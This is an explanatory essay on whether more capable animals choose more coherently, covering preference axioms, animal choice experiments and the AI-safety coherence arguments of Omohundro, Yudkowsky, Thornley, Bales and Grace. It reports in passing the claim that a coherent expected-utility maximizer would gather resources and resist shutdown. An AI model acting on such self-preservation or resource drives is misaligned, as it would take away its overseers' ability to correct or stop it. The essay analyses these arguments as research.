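# Do more cognitively capable animals have more coherent preferences?

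## What are coherent preferences?

In decision theory, a preference is a comparison between two options, and an agent's preferences are coherent when they satisfy certain consistency conditions. The best known is transitivity, which requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Economists and philosophers wrote these conditions with people in mind, but since the 1990s biologists have also tested them on other organisms, from brainless slime moulds to monkeys.

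Some arguments about advanced AI assume that greater capability, meaning the ability to solve a wider range of problems, makes an agent's preferences more coherent. In the limit, on this view, the agent maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes. Animals differ enormously in capability, so we can check whether capability and coherence go together by comparing them. The answer depends heavily on which condition for coherence we test, because some are easy to meet and others are failed by many human adults.

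### From choices to preferences

An animal cannot report what it prefers, so experimenters infer its preferences from its choices. Economists call this revealed preference. The experimenter offers A and B many times, swapping their positions so that a habit of going left is not mistaken for a preference for A, and counts the choices. Animals rarely pick the same option every time. In *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (Rivalan, Winter and Nachev, 2017), mice kept visiting all four water dispensers in their cage long after they could have learned which ones were most rewarding. Experimenters therefore define a preference by how often the animal chooses each option. *Risky choice* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz, 2022), for instance, counted a rhesus monkey as preferring A to B if it chose A in more than half of the trials, by a margin too large to attribute to chance, and as indifferent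 if it chose each option half the time.

This procedure doesn't depend on how the animal arrives at its choice. Economists describe a consistent chooser as acting "as if" it maximized utility, a number for how much it values each option, and that description could fit an organism that doesn't calculate anything. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, applied this description to a worm with 302 neurons. They stress that consistent choice neither requires reasoning nor shows that it took place.

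The word "rational" tends to blur this point. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, takes up a distinction that the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik drew in 2006 between three senses of the word:

- Philosophers and psychologists mostly mean sound reasoning, in which an agent forms its beliefs for appropriate reasons.
- Economists mean consistent choice, whatever process lies behind it.
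- Biologists mean behaviour that maximizes fitness.

Katzen and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction and add that none of these requires any of the others. An animal might choose consistently without reasoning, or leave many offspring by following a rule of thumb that sometimes produces inconsistent choices. Asking whether more capable animals have more coherent preferences means asking whether they choose more consistently.

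Bateson (2010), in *Rational Choice Behavior*, warns against confusing transitive choice with transitive inference. A baboon makes a transitive inference when it knows that A dominates B and B dominates C, and works out that A must dominate C. Someone who chooses cherries over pears, pears over apples and cherries over apples has made transitive choices, which may involve no inference.

### Choices between pairs

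Completeness is the condition that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Animal experiments provide little evidence about it, because most make the animal choose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out, if preferences are nothing more than choices, completeness holds automatically whenever the agent has to choose. In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021), the monkeys could refuse to choose, but they seldom did, and only for pairs of low value, which the experimenters left out of later tests.

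Transitivity is easier to violate. It fails fully when an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A (a preference cycle). Such an agent may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own preferences (a "money pump"). If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can rank the options from best to worst, allowing ties, and give preferred options higher numbers that record only this order.

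Since animals choose probabilistically, researchers use graded versions of the condition. Suppose an animal takes A over B in 70% of trials and B over C in 80%. By the definitions in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, its choices satisfy

- strong stochastic transitivity if it takes A over C at least 80% of the time, the larger of the two earlier figures;
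- moderate stochastic transitivity if it does so at least 70% of the time, the smaller figure;
- weak stochastic transitivity if it does so at least 50% of the time.

Below 50%, the majority choices form a cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives the reasoning behind the strong form. If every option has a value on a single scale, and only the difference between two values affects how reliably the agent picks the better option, then A and C, which differ most, should be the easiest pair to get right. An animal can fail the strong form and still rank all its options without a cycle, as the monkeys in the 2021 experiment occasionally did. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues tested 141 triplets of juice amounts and found that all of them satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, while 125 (89%) satisfied the strong form. A report of "intransitive" choice could therefore mean a true cycle or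 only a much milder failure of the strong form.

The number of options also affects how easily an animal can pass a transitivity test by chance. Three options make three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice, and *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) notes that six of these patterns are transitive. An animal that chose at random would therefore look transitive three times out of four. With five options, only 120 of the 1,024 patterns are transitive, so the same animal would pass about 12% of the time. *Transitivity of preferences* argues that an animal can also fail without ever having held cyclic preferences, because if its ranking shifts between trials, its overall choice frequencies can form a cycle.

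### Adding a third option

Two more conditions concern how adding an option affects the choice between A and B. Regularity holds if adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one already there. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds if the odds of choosing A over B, P(A)/P(B), do not depend on which other options are present.

In a hummingbird experiment that Bateson describes, flower A holds 20 microlitres of nectar at 40% sugar, and flower B holds 40 microlitres at 20%. A third flower, with 10 microlitres at 30%, is worse than A in both volume and sweetness, but sweeter than B. Researchers call such an option a decoy. If choices between A and B shift after it is added, the shift is called a decoy effect, also known as the attraction or asymmetric dominance effect. Suppose, with invented percentages, that a bird picks A and B 50% of the time each before the decoy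 is added. Here are three things it might do afterwards.

| Choices of A / B / decoy | Odds of A to B | Regularity | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 2 to 1 | violated | violated |
| 48% / 40% / 12% | 1.2 to 1 | satisfied | violated |
| 45% / 45% / 10% | 1 to 1 | satisfied | satisfied |

If visits to A, B and the decoy split 60/30/10, A's share has risen from 50% to 60% although nothing about A has changed. If they split 48/40/12, both original flowers have lost visits, as one might expect with a new competitor, but B has lost more than A. If they split 45/45/10, A and B have lost the same amount.

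Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) point out in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* that any violation of regularity also violates IIA. If the odds among the old options stay fixed, a new option that takes any share of the choices shrinks all the old shares by the same factor, so none of them can rise. A violation of IIA need not violate regularity, as the 48/40/12 case shows. Researchers found violations of IIA first. In the 1970s the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that adding an option similar to an existing one changes the odds among the originals. Duncan Luce, who had worked out much of the mathematics of probabilistic choice, then remarked that regularity was the only axiom of rational choice that no data had yet violated. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto soon used decoys to produce a violation of regularity.

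An animal can choose transitively between pairs of options and still violate both of these conditions when a third option is present, so transitivity tests would not detect the violations.

### Prices and budgets

A more thorough test varies the price of each option. Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend, at prices taken from an example by Katzen and colleagues. On Monday, apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. On Tuesday, the prices swap, and the shopper buys 3 apples and 2 oranges.

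These purchases contradict each other if the shopper always prefers more fruit. Monday's $8 could have bought 4 apples and 2 oranges, which is Tuesday's basket plus an apple. The shopper passed that up, so they must prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. But Tuesday's $8 could have bought 2 apples and 4 oranges, which is Monday's basket plus an orange. By the same argument, the shopper must prefer Tuesday's basket to Monday's, and no utility function can rank each basket above the other.

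The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that arise across a chain of purchases. If the choices show, directly or through a chain, that basket x is at least as good as basket y, then x must not have been cheaper than y when the shopper bought y. GARP is attractive because of a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, which *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* sets out. The theorem states that a continuous utility function that rises with quantity and has diminishing returns fits the choices if and only if they satisfy GARP. Katzen and colleagues point out that neither transitive choices between pairs nor choices that stay the same when a third option is added are sufficient evidence of utility maximization in the way that satisfying GARP is.

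For an animal, time or scarcity can take the place of money. The worms received two kinds of bacteria at various relative abundances, so that eating more of one meant eating less of the other. Researchers can measure how severe violations are with Afriat's efficiency index, which makes GARP useful for comparisons. When there are only two goods, as there were for the worms, no indirect violation can occur without a direct one somewhere in the data, so the test adds little about longer chains of preference.

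### Gambles

All of this can be done with rewards that the animal is sure to get. Expected utility is about gambles, and a ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with four outcomes numbered 0, 2, 4 and 5, from worst to best. A coin toss between outcomes 2 and 4 averages 3, and a toss between 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But if the numbers record only the order, the best outcome could just as well be numbered 10, and the second toss would then average 5. Comparing gambles requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are, and two further conditions supply this.

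Continuity concerns three options, with A preferred to B and B to C. It holds if there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise:

pA + (1 − p)C ~ B

The value of p then measures where B lies between C and A, so if p is 3/4, B is three quarters of the way up from C to A. An animal would violate continuity if it always chose the larger reward, however unlikely, and considered the odds only to break ties, though its preferences would still be complete and transitive.

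The independence axiom holds if mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. So if A is preferred to B, then for any gamble G and any probability p above zero,

pA + (1 − p)G ≻ pB + (1 − p)G

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Suppose a monkey prefers a sure 0.25 ml of juice to an 80% chance of 0.5 ml. Now mix each option with a 75% chance of getting nothing. The monkey faces a 25% chance of 0.25 ml against a 20% chance of 0.5 ml, and by the axiom it should still go for the smaller amount. With the utility of no juice set at zero, its original choice implies that u(0.25) is greater than 0.8 × u(0.5), and dividing both sides by four gives the second comparison. Many people switch to the larger prize in choices like this. The economist Maurice Allais made such reversals famous in the 1950s.

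John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern tied the conditions together in 1944. According to their theorem, preferences over gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility,

EU = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ)

where the gamble yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ. The function is fixed apart from the choice of zero point and unit, much like a temperature scale.

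Transitivity is only one of four requirements, so passing a test of it does not show that an animal maximizes expected utility. In the 2021 experiment, the monkeys' choices formed no cycles in any of the 141 triplets. A year later, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz tested the independence axiom with monkeys in the same laboratory. These monkeys violated it, mostly by changing how strongly they favoured an option and only occasionally by reversing their preference.

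The independence axiom is easy to confuse with independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). IIA requires that an agent's preference between A and B stay the same when a third option is added. The independence axiom requires that the preference stay the same when the same outcome is mixed into both A and B with the same probability, which still leaves only two options. The flowers in the decoy example involved no chance, and the juice example had no third option. Evidence that an animal ignores decoys is therefore not evidence that it satisfies the independence axiom.

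### A testable question

Whether more capable animals are more coherent has to be tested one condition at a time, since an animal may pass one and fail another. The test is whether, among organisms facing comparable choices, those that can solve a wider range of problems violate a given condition less often or less severely. This requires a proxy for capability, such as the number of neurons or performance on a set of learning tasks. The choices compared must also be made in a similar state, because the axioms constrain preferences at a single time and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes, an agent that changes its mind has not broken them. If coherence rises with capability, then from worms to bees to apes, preference cycles should become rarer, decoys should move choices less and GARP violations should shrink. If the rates stay flat or climb, the animal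 evidence counts against the assumption that coherence rises with capability.

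## Why expect more capable agents to be more coherent?

The usual reason is that incoherence is wasteful. An agent with a preference cycle can lose food, money or time for nothing. An agent that is good at solving problems should be able to find and stop such losses, or the process that produced it may already have done so. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture to AI researchers, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person would keep driving from city to city, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards.

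Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, thought markets and natural selection both push agents away from such behaviour, because rivals profit from it. But rivals can only exploit the weaknesses they have found. An AI that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to look for all its weaknesses, including those nobody had exploited yet, and to fix them if the repair didn't take too many resources. In the limit, it would maximize expected utility. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) lists this among the "drives" of advanced AI systems, which are tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

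Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, developed the argument in articles for Arbital, a reference website. The two main ones are *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*.

### The argument in steps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion, in order to attack it:

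1. There are theorems which show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and matches it in all others. "Represent" has the same "as if" sense here as it did for the worms.

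People who use the argument usually add that an expected utility maximizer would pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down, which is why the argument matters for AI safety. This claim also assumes that we can predict something about what an agent will do from knowing that it is coherent.

### A money pump in pellets

Suppose an animal prefers a grape to a nut, a nut to a raisin, and a raisin to a grape, and would give up one food pellet to swap any of these foods for the one it prefers. It starts with a raisin and ten pellets. A trader then offers it three swaps.

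| Swap, at one pellet each | The animal now has |
|---|---|
| None yet | Raisin, 10 pellets |
| Raisin for nut | Nut, 9 pellets |
| Nut for grape | Grape, 8 pellets |
| Grape for raisin | Raisin, 7 pellets |

In each swap, the animal got something it preferred and was willing to give up pellets for, but it ends up with the same raisin it started with and three fewer pellets. If it had refused every offer, it would still have a raisin and ten pellets, so accepting them was a dominated strategy. The trader can repeat the swaps immediately, and after three rounds the animal has one pellet left.

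Reversing any one of the three preferences stops the pump. If the animal preferred grapes to raisins, it would refuse the last swap, having given up two pellets for a food it likes better than the one it started with. The example gives no reason to reverse one preference rather than another. As Yudkowsky says of a similar cycle among pizza toppings, any consistent order would avoid the loss.

The pump works only if the animal cares about pellets, keeps the same preferences throughout, and takes each offer without thinking about the next. Even without a trader, an animal with cyclic preferences among three feeding sites could waste energy walking between them, much like Omohundro's driver.

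Yudkowsky also describes a pump for agents that violate the independence axiom. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. If both chances are halved, most people prefer the 45% chance of $5 million to the 50% chance of $1 million. The pump uses a coin and a switch that starts at A. Heads pays nothing. Tails pays a certain $1 million if the switch is at A, and a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, a player with these preferences favors the 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player now favors the certain $1 million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. The player has then lost two pennies and is left with the original bet. If the coin lands heads, the player has lost one penny for nothing. A player who foresaw the second payment could avoid both, so this pump, like the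 first one, works only on agents that do not look ahead.

### Do any theorems support it?

Thornley reviewed the theorems that people cite for the first premise and concluded that none of them establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links four axioms to expected utility, but it does not involve losses or dominated strategies. The statistician Leonard Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, does not involve losses either. "Dutch book" arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

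The closest candidate is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky names as the real argument for expected utility. According to the theorem, a policy for choosing actions in response to observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, all of them above zero. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it does not apply to an agent that lacks them. According to a note in Yudkowsky's own article, its demonstrations are intuitive arguments for thinking that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and are not themselves theorems.

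This leaves money-pump arguments, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives for each of the four axioms in a 2022 book. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. The continuity argument is also weaker than the others because, as the philosopher Adam Bales points out, it shows only that an agent that violates continuity would pay a fixed price, say a penny, to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. That might be unwise, but it is not a guaranteed loss.

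The case for coherence therefore depends heavily on completeness. Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to, because there are two ways to lack a preference between two options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

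A person with this preferential gap might also be money-pumped, by swapping the egg plus a dollar for the album and then the album for the egg alone. But their preferences don't force them to make both swaps, and they can avoid losing the dollar by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent with incomplete preferences from every money pump used to argue for completeness. The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can plan backwards from the last one. If that is right, an agent can avoid dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility.

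The discussion under the post was long and partly about words. Several commenters thought it strange to deny that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that people may use the label as they like, but that no theorem supports the first premise. Other replies dealt with the substance:

- One commenter offered a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving between any two situations, and no round trip extracts money from it. If it would pay to move from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the theorem, but noted that it only rules out preference cycles.
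- Another argued that an agent following Thornley's policy will look more and more complete from the outside, because each option it turns down limits its later choices. Thornley agreed that this would happen after a wide enough variety of decisions, but it might take a very long time.
- A third pointed out that the policy misfires after bad luck. An agent that turns down a modest prize for a lottery ticket, and wins almost nothing, should be free to accept a slightly smaller version of the modest prize. Thornley restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in between.
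- A fourth asked what the policy costs in memory, and whether it would work against a real adversary. A sheep can't turn down a wolf's offer to eat it.

Thornley's criticism of the first premise as stated seems right. The part of the premise that holds up best is the case against preference cycles, which experimenters can look for in animals.

Preferential gaps could still make laboratory results misleading. Suppose a monkey prefers a large grape to a small one, but has a preferential gap between a nut and either grape. If it takes the large grape over the small one, the nut over the large grape, and the small grape over the nut, its choices form a cycle, although its preferences do not. The monkey can't use Thornley's policy in a test that offers each pair separately and lets it eat what it chooses. It could therefore look incoherent in the test and still avoid being exploited by a trader.

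### Do advanced agents have to avoid exploitation?

The second premise is a prediction about competence. Developers will work very hard to make AI systems capable, and a system that gives things away for nothing is less capable than it could be, so we might expect their work to remove that flaw. Bales accepts that this argument has some force, but doubts that it shows AI systems will become impossible to exploit.

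The benefits of coherence may be small. An exploitable agent loses nothing until someone exploits it, and that person must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means. If the agent has cyclic preferences involving a rare mineral, only someone who has the mineral can exploit them. Coherence also doesn't protect against most of the ways people take advantage of each other, such as fraud, threats and superior knowledge of the stock market.

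Coherence also has drawbacks. An agent could use the effort it spends making its preferences consistent to learn about the stock market instead. Maximizing expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in fine enough detail, though an approximation may be feasible. A less obvious drawback is that an AI that designs a more coherent successor may object to some of the successor's choices. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it breaks the cycle by building a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

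Bales also observes that some successful institutions are exploitable. Imagine a company board with three members:

- Alice ranks the options Z, X, Y.
- Bob ranks them X, Y, Z.
- Carol ranks them Y, Z, X.

A board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. For example, Alice and Bob might outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol might choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice might choose Z over X. Many companies keep majority voting despite fierce competition, presumably because these cycles rarely hurt them or because voting has other advantages. Omohundro remarked that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. An animal with separate systems for hunger, fear and mating might have cyclic preferences for the same reason.

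Bales ends with the weaker claim that advanced AI will come closer to avoiding exploitation than it otherwise would, especially in situations it meets often or where the danger is serious. Bales also mentions the psychologist Keith Stanovich's suggestion that complex minds may violate the axioms more than simple ones do.

### Does coherence rule anything out?

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion might not rule out any behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature is a perfect maximizer of a utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch it actually makes, at the moment it makes it, and 0 to everything else. The animal in the money pump could also be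 a perfect maximizer, if it wanted to hold a raisin, a nut, a grape and a raisin again, in that order, in exchange for three pellets.

Banning such preferences altogether would be a mistake, because ordinary aims often concern a whole sequence of events. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play an entire song, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note while wrongly believing they had already played the rest. Grace's example is a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back where they started with less money, but has not been money-pumped, because they wanted the trip.

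Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, has two replies. The first is that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. The second is that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it really has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. Grace imagines an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by giving up everything except evening access. It now pays $6 a week, more than it paid at first, for a membership that can't be used in the mornings. If the program was built to get its owner a good membership and save money, its own aims are in conflict, and it may change its behaviour when it notices. This is true even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence.

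In animal experiments, researchers have to assume what the animal cares about. They might assume that a hummingbird cares about the volume and sweetness of nectar, but not the order in which it visits the flowers. Such assumptions are reasonable, and much more plausible than a utility function that values the animal's exact movements. But whenever an animal appears to violate an axiom, the assumption may be wrong, and the animal may have been consistently pursuing something else.

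### A pressure toward coherence

Grace argues that incoherence creates an incentive to become more coherent, but not that advanced agents must be coherent. The incentive can act in three ways: the agent may reform itself, the process that creates it may favour coherent designs, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. A reformed agent would probably keep its earlier aims with less conflict between them. If it used to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire.

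AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the main author, gives four conditions for the pressure to change an agent without outside help. The agent has to

- be able to detect the incoherence;
- face a realistic chance of a loss large enough to be worth dealing with;
- respond to that loss by wanting to become coherent;
- be able to alter its own preferences.

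The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, and Grace leaves open whether a truly incoherent agent should want to reform. The animal in the earlier example lost three pellets, which is bad by its own standards, but it lost them in three swaps that were each good by the same standards. It could count the lost pellets against the swaps, but it could just as well conclude that the swaps were worth the pellets.

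Grace develops this point with an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. By trading dollars for apples at one rate and back at the other, it can end up with very different amounts of both without ever making a trade it objects to. In effect, it values all these positions equally. It could then judge a more coherent set of preferences to be an improvement, but it could judge a less coherent set to be one too. Grace has the impression that people do become more coherent over time, and she would like an explanation that also applies to minds unlike ours.

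Natural selection gives one reason to expect coherent preferences in animals. An animal that wastes food may leave fewer offspring, so selection can work against the waste even if the animal meets none of the four conditions. But selection favors consistency only when it helps animals leave more offspring. It won't remove a preference cycle if the cycle is harmless, or if removing it would reduce the number of offspring more than keeping it.

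We also don't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, since people still make the choices that Allais described. She adds that engineers have sometimes quickly achieved what took evolution a very long time, so slow progress in humans does not guarantee slow progress in AI.

### Powerful agents and optimized agents

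Yudkowsky's version of the argument applies only to agents that are "sufficiently optimized", a qualification its critics sometimes overlook. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* distinguishes this from being powerful. An agent is powerful if it can solve hard problems. It is highly optimized if some strong and general process, such as training, selection or its own efforts at self-improvement, has removed its flaws. An agent built by running known algorithms on vast amounts of computing power, and prevented from modifying itself or creating other agents, could in principle be powerful but might well stay incoherent.

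Yudkowsky expects powerful agents to be highly optimized, because the practical routes to a powerful agent tend to involve a lot of optimization and such an agent would probably optimize itself. He put the probability at 75% that an agent powerful enough to threaten humanity's future will be highly optimized.

Even a highly optimized agent would not be perfectly coherent, because that takes too much computation. Yudkowsky proposes instead that humans will be unable to predict any large violation in advance. If we can work out with little computation that the agent is about to waste money on circular taxi rides, the agent can work this out too and avoid them. He allows for exceptions, including forms of incoherence that do no damage and so are not worth even a little effort to remove.

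This reasoning assumes that the agent can compute whatever its human observers can, which is not true of a bee. An experimenter can spend months designing a choice that will mislead bees, and a bee cannot do the same analysis and correct itself beforehand. So finding predictable mistakes in animals does not contradict Yudkowsky's claim about advanced AI.

### Predictions for animals

If capability itself produces coherence, more capable animals should violate every coherence condition less often, even where a mistake does them very little harm. Comparisons between species can test this directly.

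If coherence comes from the pressure of losses, we should instead expect fewer violations where they cause larger losses, whatever the species. Natural selection has been working on the ancestors of slime moulds for as long as on the ancestors of apes, so more capable animals have not necessarily been optimized more. A simple organism could be very consistent in the few choices its survival depends on, while an ape could be inconsistent about laboratory rewards that never mattered to its ancestors. The best test would compare important choices with trivial ones in the same animal, and would require an estimate of how much food or how many offspring the animal loses through each mistake. Capability might still help if clever animals are better at noticing their losses and learning from them. In that case, their violations should decline with experience, and faster than those of simpler animals.

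Some versions of the argument make no prediction about animals. Shah's point predicts nothing until we specify what an animal wants. Thornley's gives us no reason to expect complete preferences at any level of capability, though preference cycles could still become rarer. Omohundro's strongest claim is about an agent that searches its own design for every possible weakness and rewrites it. No animal can do this, so a flat trend in coherence across species would not refute the claim, and a rising trend would not confirm it, because something other than self-modification would have caused the rise.

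Like Stanovich, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has argued that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* suggests that humans and all other animals lack the coherence of an expected utility maximizer, and that such coherence may be "anti-natural" to general intelligence. But even if no animal fully maximizes expected utility, clever animals could still come closer to it than simple ones, and we can only find out whether they do by comparing them.

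## How can incoherent choice be told from noise, hunger and learning?

Species comparisons are only useful if the experiments can tell coherent animals from incoherent ones. Pooling the choices of different animals, running too few trials or feeding animals differently before each test can all make coherent animals look incoherent, and some of these practices can also hide real incoherence.

### Animals that disagree with each other

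Experimenters often pool a group's choices because a single animal makes too few to analyse alone. Suppose three crows choose between peanuts, egg and cheese, two foods at a time, and each crow has its own order of preference.

| Crow | Ranking | Peanut or egg? | Egg or cheese? | Cheese or peanut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Peanut, egg, cheese | Peanut | Egg | Peanut |
| Second | Egg, cheese, peanut | Egg | Egg | Cheese |
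| Third | Cheese, peanut, egg | Peanut | Cheese | Cheese |
| Majority | | Peanut | Egg | Cheese |

Each crow's preferences are transitive, but the group chooses peanuts over egg, egg over cheese and cheese over peanuts, each time by two to one. A researcher who looked only at the group's totals would report a preference cycle that no individual crow has.

Pooling choices across animals can also hide incoherence. If one crow's preferences run in a cycle and another's run in the opposite cycle, their choices cancel out, and the pair seems indifferent among the three foods.

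Researchers can avoid both mistakes by analysing each animal separately. If they need a ranking for the whole group, *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) suggests also reporting two figures. The "consensus error" measures how far individuals disagree with the group's ranking, and the "intransitivity ratio" measures how often choices among three options form a cycle. *Rating enrichment items by female group-housed laboratory mice* reports both for 12 mice choosing between cage objects. For the foraging toys, of which a lattice ball was the favourite, the consensus error was 29% and the intransitivity ratio was 13%. With both figures, readers can see how much of the inconsistency comes from disagreement between mice and how much from cycles in individual mice's choices.

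The same problem can arise within one animal if its preferences change over time. *Transitivity of preferences* illustrates this with a student who meets his supervisor three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each 20 times out of 30. She always picks the place closer to where she has just been teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her ranking on any given day is by distance, so it can't form a cycle. A bird that starts foraging from a different part of its territory each morning could produce the same totals.

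### Choices that vary from trial to trial

The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and four colleagues wrote a guide to these problems for animal researchers, *(Ir)rationality of Animal Choice?*. A summary from its publisher, *Key concepts, mathematical models, and statistical techniques for testing animal behavior rationality* (2021), lists the five obstacles that the guide discusses:

- Researchers have to work out what transitive preferences imply about the choices they can observe, and pooled choices can badly mislead them.
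- The mathematics is complicated when a group contains many different transitive rankings.
- Researchers often reject a straw man. If a test shows only that an animal does not choose at random, the result fits a transitive animal and a cyclic one equally well.
- The usual statistical tests are wrong for hypotheses that consist of inequalities, such as "at least 50%".
- When more than one explanation fits, researchers have to decide how much simplicity should count.

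The guide tests its methods on prominent studies of animal choice. It finds that researchers have typically given too little support for their claims, whether they called animals rational or irrational.

Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober had already set out an alternative test in *Transitivity of preferences*. They assume that an animal has a transitive ranking at every moment, but that the ranking may change between trials. This "mixture model" still limits what the animal can do. Suppose it takes A over B in 90% of trials and B over C in 90%. Each of these preferences is missing at most 10% of the time, so both are present at least 80% of the time, and by transitivity the animal has to take A over C in at least 80% of trials. In general,

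P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This is called the triangle inequality. Choices can satisfy it but violate weak stochastic transitivity, or the reverse. The supervisor's choices violate weak stochastic transitivity but satisfy the triangle inequality, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. An animal with figures of 90%, 90% and 70% satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1.

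The distinction between changeable and incoherent preferences also has some use in research on people. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the triangle inequality to choices by people with damage to part of the frontal lobe. Their preferences shifted more than usual but remained transitive.

*Transitivity of preferences* also finds errors in earlier work. With five options there are 20 possible cycles of three, but several animal studies, including experiments with honeybees, starlings and gray jays, looked for only one. Some of these studies also tested each pair of options separately for significance. With ten pairs and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% if the tests are independent. The standard correction for this makes real violations harder to find, so the paper recommends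 testing all the inequalities at once.

Counting cycles is unreliable too, because many slight violations of transitivity can be weaker evidence of incoherence than one large violation. If we toss ten fair coins 20 times each, most of them will not land heads exactly ten times, and this is no reason to think they are biased. We would have good reason to suspect bias if a single coin landed heads all 20 times. Slight violations are especially likely when an animal is nearly indifferent between the options but has to choose, because its choices are then close to coin tosses.

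These corrections removed most of the evidence for cycles in people. Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment, the best-known report of intransitive human choice, used eight students picked from 18 because they seemed prone to cycles. Six broke the triangle inequality, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Regenwetter and his coauthors then repeated the experiment with 18 unselected students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices broke the inequality significantly, both from the same student.

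The evidence from an experiment on gray jays held up better when the paper reanalysed it. Four of the 12 birds still violated the inequality significantly, where chance would produce fewer than one. This is fairly strong evidence against the mixture model for those birds, though the model also assumes that they are never indifferent, and indifference could have contributed to the violations.

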